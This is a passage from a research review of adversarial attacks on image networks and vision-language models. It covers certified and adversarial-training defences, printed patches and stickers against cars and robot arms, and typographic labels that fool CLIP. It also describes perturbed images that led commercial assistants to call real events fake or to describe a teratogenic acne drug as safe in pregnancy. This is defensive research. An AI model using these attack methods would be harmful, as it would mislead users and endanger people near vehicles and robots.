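A radius of 1.16 covers some conspicuous changes, such as switching one colour value from black to full brightness (a change of length 1) or shifting 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale. But it doesn't cover the faint change of shifting all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by a single step, which has a length of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. The leaderboard's budget of 4/255 allows changes four times as long, about 6.1. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotations, which alter many values by large amounts. Within the radius,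 it ensures only that the answer stays constant, and that answer may be wrong.

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from many noisy copies. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty, and every answer requires many runs of the network. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later researchers used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and some proved limits on what smoothing can do.

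Other methods prove robustness by tracking the range of values each layer could produce for any permitted change to the image. They avoid random sampling but have been hard to scale up. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tested its new training method on a seven-layer network and small pictures, and permitted changes of only 1/255 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

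### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Many open vision-language models take their image encoder from CLIP, so an attack on the encoder affects every model built on it. Earlier defences briefly trained a finished CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a new CLIP on about a billion images, using attacked images throughout the training of its image network. They note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training.

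Their CLIP labelled 74.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, and 60.0% under attack with a budget of 4/255. The original CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The best of the briefly retrained versions scored 42.5% under attack. Outside ImageNet, the difference was much larger. On a set of car photographs, the new model scored 88.0% under attack and the next best 12.7%, probably because the older defences had been retrained on ImageNet alone and had overfitted to its pictures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the new model was larger and had different training data.

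Wang and colleagues then built versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on these encoders. The table gives each version's accuracy on questions about everyday photographs.

| Version of LLaVA | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CLIP briefly retrained on attacked images (FARE) | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New robust CLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
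| New robust CLIP, with adversarial training of LLaVA too | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Training LLaVA itself on attacked images helped mainly at the larger budget and lowered its scores on clean images by about five points. When Wang and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP, the model became useless. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) confirmed that adversarial training of the whole model makes it perform worse on both clean and attacked images unless the encoder is already robust. It also found that encoders trained on attacked images with captions transferred well to LLaVA, while those trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs transferred poorly.

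Malik and colleagues report that randomly transforming the image raised ordinary models' accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who did. Athalye and colleagues had already broken randomised defences by averaging over the random choices.

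### Whether longer reasoning helps

Giving reasoning models more time to reason is a possible defence that doesn't require training on adversarial images. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often, in many cases almost never. There were important exceptions, and the work mainly concerned language models. Follow-up research such as *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) also dealt with text.

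The evidence on altered images is less encouraging. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that other researchers had altered to mislead commercial models. Frontier models with extra reasoning were less robust on it than smaller, adversarially trained vision-language models. The smaller models only described the pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose a label from each description. A plausible explanation is that reasoning depends on the image encoder's output. If the encoder represents a dog as a cat, further reasoning has little information with which to correct the error. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

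*ORCA* (2025) describes a reasoning system that questions a vision-language model and several small vision models, looks for contradictions and revises its answer. The system is meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't there, but it also made them more robust to altered images. Attacks transfer less well between dissimilar networks, which would explain the gain. A single change computed against all of the models together would be a harder test.

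### Robustness to one kind of change

Adversarial training within a budget set in one norm leaves out some of the attacks allowed by a budget in another. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single value move by 127 steps, while the L-infinity budget allows only 8. Athalye and colleagues, whose tests otherwise supported adversarial training, cautioned that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

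Robustness can also fall sharply just beyond the training budget, as it did in a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3. The network still showed considerable resistance to L2 changes, but they measured this only with projected gradient descent, so its true resistance may be lower.

Rotation is a clearer failure, since the MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues tested became more vulnerable to it after training against pixel changes.

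Robustness depends on the images, even with the same norm and budget. Wang and colleagues' robust CLIP withstood attacks on 88.0% of the car photographs but labelled only 5.0% of attacked satellite images correctly. Even without an attack, it labelled only 37.8% of satellite images correctly, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP.

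## Fooling cameras, vehicles and image-reading assistants

The attacks described so far change an image file that goes straight into the network. Someone who wants to mislead a car or a robot usually can't reach that file and has to change something in front of the camera. Printers can't reproduce every colour, cameras add noise, and the distance, angle and light vary between frames. The attacker also can't control the background, and a change of one step in each pixel value may be too faint for a camera to record.

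*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first attack to work in the physical world. In 2016, they printed altered photographs that still misled a classifier when photographed with a phone. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car's distance from a sign changes as it approaches. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs so that YOLO, a network that locates objects, would miss the signs, then photographed printed copies. At half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with one iterative attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 27% and 28%.

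Distance can erase a pattern. Suppose a change shifts neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8, −8. From farther away, each camera pixel averages two printed pixels, so the shifts cancel to 0. The coarser pattern +8, +8, −8, −8 becomes +8, −8 and survives. The attacks that Lu and colleagues tried did nothing to favour patterns that survive this averaging.

### Computing one change for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the changing view in the computation. Let t be a randomly chosen view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. For an original x, their method looks for the altered version x′ that maximises the average, over many t, of

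log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · ‖t(x′) − t(x)‖

The first term rewards views that the network assigns to the class the attacker chose. The second penalises visible change, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At every step, the method draws new views and follows the average gradient. For a solid object, x is its surface colouring, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Fooling the network across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change.

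Colouring a 3D-printed object can make the network Inception-v3 mislabel it from many viewpoints. A turtle coloured to be labelled "rifle" received that label in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. A baseball coloured to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. The network correctly labelled prints of both objects with ordinary colouring every time. Changing the viewpoint is therefore not enough to prevent such an attack, at least when the attacker knows the network's weights.

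### Patches and stop signs

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used a conspicuous patch instead of trying to hide the change. They computed it by averaging over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it works in almost any scene. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

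Brown and colleagues digitally inserted patches at random places in 400 test photographs for each patch size. Patches computed on four networks also worked on a fifth, and much better than a picture of a real toaster. Another company's phone app was harder to mislead, and the patch had to fill a significant part of the image. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier, which gives one label to a scene with several objects, learns to pick the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. If they are right, a network that detects objects separately should report a toaster but still report the banana.

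Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern from photographs of signs under varied conditions and from simulated changes. They tested it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The table gives the share of pictures that each network labelled with the attackers' chosen speed limit.

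| Network | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained on German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these answers were only slightly more probable than "stop". At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first network gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The attackers had also built both networks, knew their weights and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a looser, partly random crop, the success rates fell to about 70% and 60%.

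A car has to find a stop sign in the scene, which requires an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from Eykholt's team and found that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had worked on that paper, partly reversed its conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they made physical objects that fooled two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although this took large changes.

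### Tests on production cars

The most direct test of the objection used cars that anyone could buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They drove at 5 miles per hour past signs with stickers on the roof of a parking garage. The stickers were meant to keep the cars from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Because carmakers keep their networks secret, the team designed the stickers using public ones.

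The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network, with three runs each. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both hiding the stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks.

Three of the four cars also stored what they had detected. After a sign had been visible for only one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. This makes a sign harder to hide but easier to fake. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability p. Then the overall chances of success are

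- hiding a real sign: pⁿ
- making the car register a false one: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten frames, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each frame succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time, while a false sign that works 10% of the time in each frame succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less. Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it.

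*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports driving production cars past false signs ten times per scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of the runs. The test did not record whether the cars slowed down.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A car that misses an object in some frames may still drive correctly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets without affecting the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Such programs may combine cameras with GPS and laser scanners,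 and their other modules can cancel a false steering command. Attacks that made a vehicle stop often worked on several programs, while other attacks needed more adaptation to each one.

Some attacks do change how a vehicle steers. *Beyond Crash* (2026) showed a small physical vehicle a sequence of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle was always told to go straight, but it followed the complete sequence of left, straight and right in both test environments. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on driving planners in simulation. On one recorded drive, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for a planner called DiffusionDrive and from 8.3% to 25.0% for another. All four rates are multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 scenes.

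Attacks may also work better in simulation than in reality. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that hid a real 1:18 scale model from three groups of networks in 66% to 73% of tests, less often than in the CARLA simulator. The simulated scenes did not precisely match the real ones.

Black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot with two cameras misjudge its distance to an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). These systems estimate distance by finding the same point in both pictures, and a repeating pattern creates several plausible matches.

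### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bottle into the pot" into movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested one with 7 billion parameters, OpenVLA, on a real robot arm. They computed a patch from only the opening frames of a task, printed it 18 centimetres wide and stood it in the workspace. Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without:

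| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

Any unfamiliar object in view might disturb such a robot, and this comparison had no harmless patch as a control. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) included one in tests of OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The model failed 23.5% of the tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. With an adversarial patch, it failed 100% when the attacker knew the model's weights and 86.0% when the attacker did not. In a demonstration on a real arm, the robot stopped when the researchers brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they brought it back.

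Attackers without access to the model's weights have also succeeded outside simulation, though in few trials. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that all three runs of each of three tasks failed with the patch in view. It also notes that a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly compensate for wrong decisions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) describes a reusable patch that disrupts the handling of one object, which the attacker selects by where they place the patch.

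### A written label that overrides the object

An attacker can mislead CLIP without any computation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. One of their examples was an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note. The Decoder reported that CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, and a dog pictured with the word "pizza" as a pizza. When dollar signs were placed over a poodle, CLIP answered "piggy bank".

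Attacks of this kind are called typographic. A patch or an altered turtle needs optimisation because the attacker doesn't know in advance which pattern will activate the features for "toaster" or "rifle". CLIP has learned to recognise written words, so a word activates features that a photograph of the object would also activate, and the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor repeated queries. OpenAI, where Goh and colleagues worked, traced the weakness to the model's high level of abstraction. The network recognises the word correctly but gives it more weight than the object when choosing a label.

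Later models share this weakness, which OpenAI considered a peculiarity of CLIP in 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 vision-language models. Misleading text lowered their accuracy by an average of 26%, and text added digitally had much the same effect as real handwriting. According to *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), the experiments in *CHAI* (2025) showed that words placed in a scene can also redirect a robot's actions.

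### Assistants that describe something else

Attacks on AI assistants avoid the problems of printing and viewing distance, because people upload image files directly. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models to alter pictures and relied on the same alterations to fool commercial models. In most tests, they changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

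One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the first moon landing, altered so that their embeddings resembled the embedding of the words "fake news". The researchers asked each model five times per picture whether the event was real. Another test used 90 portraits of ten celebrities, each altered to look to a network like one of the other nine celebrities.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the celebrity the attackers chose | Did not name the right celebrity |
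|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

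The first column counts every "fake" answer, including any that a model would have given for the unaltered photograph. The portraits show that it is much easier to stop a model from recognising a person than to make it name a specific other person.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to alter successfully, probably because the models could still read it. The ability to read text, which makes CLIP vulnerable to a handwritten note, thus offers some protection here. Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 32 steps for a photograph of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, altering it so that the models would mistake the medicine for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models then described the medicine as safe during pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning.

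Other attacks make a model describe an entirely different scene. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows altered pictures that GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all described as boats at a marina, the scene the attackers had chosen. Some responses to other pictures kept details of the original or mentioned distortions. The weakness has lasted through several generations of models. In examples from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), the older GPT-4o described a monkey as a baseball player, and Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

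Searching the web may not correct an assistant's mistake. When Zhang and colleagues submitted an altered portrait to Google's reverse image search, it returned results about the person the attackers had chosen, not the one in the picture.

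## Whether the two failures have one cause

The argument that connects the two failures started from a cup whose handle stays attached while an attack changes its pixels. It needs three premises:

1. Networks recognise objects from local features, such as texture and the shape of edges.
2. An attack alters local features but leaves the arrangement of objects and parts intact.
3. Such an attack would not fool a system that used the arrangement.

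If all three are true, a successful attack is evidence that a network doesn't represent relations.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, make a milder version of this argument. They write that image classifiers "have at best an implicit representation" of a scene's three-dimensional structure and its objects, and that explicit representations appear to make networks more robust. They consider the absence of explicit representations one of four likely reasons why attacks affect networks more than people. The others are less varied training data, training for a single task, and a lack of feedback connections.

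The premise about local features fits ResNet-50 fairly well but not DINOv2 or SigLIP, which solved most of the anagrams. The premise about attacks is true of small pixel changes. The last premise is the weakest because a network must work out the arrangement from pixel values, and an attacker can change those values to make the network get the arrangement wrong.

A toy network that only judges sameness illustrates this. It takes the matching values u_i and v_i of two objects, multiplies each difference by a weight w_i, and adds up the results:

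score = Σ w_i (u_i − v_i)

It answers "same" if the score is between −1 and 1, so two identical objects, which score 0, count as the same. Suppose each object has 200 values and every weight has size 0.1. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift one object's values in the direction of the weights and the other's in the opposite direction. The score then changes by

2 × (8/255) × 0.1 × 200 ≈ 1.25

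and the answer becomes "different", although people would still see two matching objects. The network computes a relation and nothing else, yet a small change fools it. Using relations could still make attacks harder in practice, which only experiments can show.

### Pasting an elephant into a living room

The best evidence for a link comes from a test in which one object changes how a network labels others. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into other photographs at many positions, and ran object detectors on the edited images. As an elephant was moved around a living room, one of the strongest detectors of the time sometimes missed it and once labeled it a chair. The elephant also caused the detector to stop detecting a cup and a book and to change a chair's label to couch.

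They measured the effect on 29 photographs, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. At each position, they paired the detector's boxes with those from the original photograph, allowing only boxes with the same label to match, and computed

S = (total overlap of the matched boxes) / max(n − 1, n₀)

where n₀ is the number of boxes in the original and n the number after pasting. The −1 allows for the pasted object itself. Suppose the detector first found four objects, and afterwards finds three of them plus the elephant. If each of the three boxes overlaps its original by 0.9, S is 2.7/4, or about 0.68.

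S fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% of those where the pasted object didn't overlap any of the original boxes. Much of the effect therefore came from covering other objects, but the pasted object also affected some objects it didn't touch.

The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked everything outside the cat's box, but the label didn't change. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label became "cat". Putting random values outside the box then changed it to "dog". These results suggest that features from elsewhere in the picture had leaked into the cat's classification. Rosenfeld and colleagues connect this leakage to the binding problem and consider it "perhaps the root cause for most of the observed phenomena".

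If they are right, mixing up the features of different objects can cause wrong labels as well as wrong relations. But a pasted elephant is a large change, and no attacker computed it to mislead the network. It also has unnaturally sharp edges and may create a combination of objects that never occurred in training. Some of the distant effects could occur because detectors routinely discard overlapping boxes, so losing one box can bring back another. The cat is a single example, and the detectors date from 2018.

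### Noise and rotation

Random changes to a picture can also affect relational judgements. Minegishi and colleagues varied the colour and size of every object in their matching test, with standard deviations of up to 80 for colour (on a 0 to 255 scale) and 8 pixels for size. They intended each object to keep its category, so that a small red circle would still count as small and red. When the variation was greatest, Gemma 4 E4B's share of relational choices fell from about 75% to 50%, while that of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fell from about 100% to 92%. The smaller of two InternVL3 models fell from about 25% to 10%, and the larger fell by 8 or 9 percentage points.

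This noise weakens the relation itself. In the pattern small-large-small, it makes the two small objects only roughly the same size instead of exactly the same size. The test also measures preference, so a score of 50% may mean that Gemma 4 E4B no longer favoured either picture. The smaller InternVL3 model, by contrast, moved further towards matching objects. Neither result shows how a computed attack would affect the models.

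In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) rotated and degraded photographs and asked models about the relations between objects in them. The table shows accuracy before and after a quarter turn clockwise.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
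| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |

A quarter turn can move a cup from the left of a bowl to above it, though Shin and colleagues call the distortions mild. The scoring still follows the original photograph, so a model that describes the picture as it appears will lose marks. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Shin and colleagues reply that people mentally turn such pictures upright.

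GPT-5.1 could still judge the relations once the rotated pictures were turned upright. When a small separate network corrected the orientation first, GPT-5.1 scored 95.0% on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about actions and 73.8% on those about spatial relations, almost the same as with the original photographs (95.4% and 74.1%). Telling it that the picture had been rotated hardly helped.

Blur, pixelation, speckles and oversaturated colours reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy to between 62% and 65% on the spatial questions and to about 92% on the questions about actions. Shin and colleagues did not check whether GPT-5.1 could still name the objects in the degraded pictures, so it may have made some of these errors because it no longer recognised the objects.

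### Attacks on systems that compare or combine objects

If a lack of structure made networks vulnerable, networks with more structure built in should be harder to attack. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares two systems that answer questions about photographs. MCB uses the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a network from smaller modules to suit each question.

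The attack made both systems give the attackers' chosen answer on all 100 hand-picked questions that both had answered correctly. In a larger test with 6,000 question-answer pairs and five photographs, it succeeded 94.7% to 95.2% of the time against MCB and 94.3% to 96.2% against N2NMN, depending on the photograph.

Bayes' theorem shows how little a successful attack then reveals about structure. Let the odds be those that a system lacks structure:

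new odds = old odds × P(success if structure is absent) / P(success if structure is present)

If both probabilities are about 95%, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The comparison is rough because MCB had also trained on more data. The attackers knew both systems' weights and could change the pixel values by a root-mean-square average of up to 20 steps, so a lower limit might have revealed a difference between the systems.

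N2NMN assigned somewhat lower probabilities to the attackers' answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relied more on the question and less on the picture, since it gave fewer distinct answers overall. Relying less on the picture makes a system harder to mislead with an altered one, regardless of how well it judges relations.

Adversarial images can also make a model mislabel objects that it locates correctly. DenseCap draws boxes around regions of an image and describes each region. Xu and colleagues designed an attack to change the descriptions but not the boxes. In one example, DenseCap still found the plates in a photograph but described each of them as "a window on a building".

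An attacker can also leave the objects as they are and change only their arrangement. Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, trained a program to move objects in CLEVR scenes so that a model would change its answer. An automatic check rejected any scene in which the true answer had changed. For instance, if the question is how many cubes there are, moving a sphere should not change the answer.

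When the program trained on sets of ten questions, it reduced the relation network's average accuracy from 93.2% to 80.5%. On the worst set, accuracy fell from 100% to 47%. With sets of 1,000 questions, a single program was much less effective at misleading the network, and average accuracy was 90.5%. The most accurate model, MDETR, dropped from 99.7% to 93.7% on sets of ten. Training the relation network on rearranged scenes made it only slightly more robust.

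These scenes expose weak relational reasoning in a network designed to compare objects. They don't show that the same weakness makes pixel attacks possible, because Mouselinos and colleagues never altered individual pixels.

Networks that separate a scene into objects have a mixed record with other kinds of change. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, found that these networks usually coped when one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. Their performance varied much more when the change to the picture was less structured. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) concludes that such networks "are not inherently robust to image corruptions", and that even training on corrupted images doesn't guarantee robustness. A pixel attack spreads across the whole picture, so it is more like these corruptions than like one oddly coloured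 object, but neither result comes from testing an attack.

### How the same changes affect people

People use the arrangement of objects and parts, and small pixel changes rarely fool them. This is probably the main reason the last premise seems plausible. But pixel changes computed to fool networks do influence people a little.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed changes of 32 steps per pixel value that misled ten convolutional networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

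The altered pictures might simply have been harder to see, so the experimenters also tried flipping the changes upside down before adding them to the pictures. The flipped changes were just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and they had almost no effect on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the original changes than with the flipped ones. In another test, both labels were wrong, and people chose the one the picture had been altered towards, such as "dog" for an aeroplane, more than half the time.

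Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect even when people could look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a certain object. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With changes of only two steps per pixel value, people chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time. A network that was not used to compute the changes did so 85.3% of the time. When people saw a single altered picture with no time limit, they made few mistakes.

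Researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common in how they interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could often anticipate the labels that networks gave to these images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement between people and networks fell to nearly chance. Such guessing is a less convincing explanation for the results of the later experiment with paired photographs, whose differences were much subtler.

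So a system can use relations and still be somewhat sensitive to these attacks. The attacks affect people far less than networks, and people's use of structure may be one reason. But an attacker can't compute a gradient through a person's brain, so these experiments measure only how well attacks transfer from networks to people. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people might be much more vulnerable to attacks designed for them.

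They also suggest that feedback in the brain helps protect people from adversarial images when they have more time to look. Kim and colleagues proposed that brains use feedback to separate objects before comparing them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expected feedback to reduce leakage between objects. A lack of feedback could therefore contribute to both failures. But neither ability requires feedback, since ResNet-50 learned to judge sameness without it and adversarial training makes networks without it more robust.

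### Pictures that divide robust classifiers

If networks became robust by representing objects as people do, the most robust networks should also classify unfamiliar pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The classifiers' robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

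The team used an image generator to make pictures on which two classifiers disagreed. For a pair of classifiers and two categories, A and B, a search procedure adjusted the generator's input to minimise

−log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to picture x. The total is 1.39 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.21 if both are 0.9, so the search favours pictures that one classifier confidently calls a lion, say, and the other a race car. There were six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories. With three pictures for each combination, this made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each classified 168 of them by choosing between the two categories, so every picture received ten judgements.

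| What predicted a person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures made to divide them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures made to divide the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | about 85% to 87% |

The figures near 50% are less striking than they look, because the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. The two classifiers always chose different categories and the person had to choose one of the two, so each answer agreed with exactly one classifier. One of the four could still have matched people closely while the others did worse, and in a simulation of that case it scored about 86%. In the experiment, none of the four stood out, even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account,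 they found a weak match with people only for the two convolutional networks.

The 17 other classifiers are a better test, because the team didn't use them to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones.

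Reznik and colleagues say that this isn't a failure of robustness in the usual sense, because adversarial training covers only small changes to photographs and these pictures can be far outside that range. They tested how networks categorize images, not how they judge relations between objects. Their results still give reason not to infer human-like vision from robust accuracy, and to doubt that networks must represent objects as people do to resist attacks.

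### One failure without the other

If both failures had a single cause, removing one should remove the other. Several kinds of system don't fit this pattern:

| System | Arrangement and relations | Small computed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks with ordinary ImageNet training | often ignore arrangement | easily fool them |
| Adversarially trained image networks | little or no better | fool them much less often |
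| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | choose the relation in nearly every matching trial | can fool them, even when computed on other networks |
| People | use both readily | influence them slightly |

The adversarially trained networks became more robust but improved little or not at all on the anagrams. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on relations but were misled by altered photographs or portraits. A successful attack is therefore poor evidence that a model can't judge relations between objects, and good scores on relational tests give little reason to expect it to resist attacks.

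The matching test is easy, and current models still misjudge relations they have to infer, such as those from another viewpoint. A defender of the argument could point this out, but doing so makes the argument hard to test. Almost any model will fail some harder relational task, so every successful attack could then count as a sign of missing relations.

Overlapping features may still contribute to both failures. Vision-language models mix up objects whose internal vectors are similar, and attacks on small networks exploit features that share directions. The kind of overlap differs somewhat, since binding errors involve objects that share a colour or shape, while attacks can combine unrelated features. Researchers could test the idea by training a network to keep the features of different objects apart, without using attacked images, and then measuring whether its robust accuracy rises.
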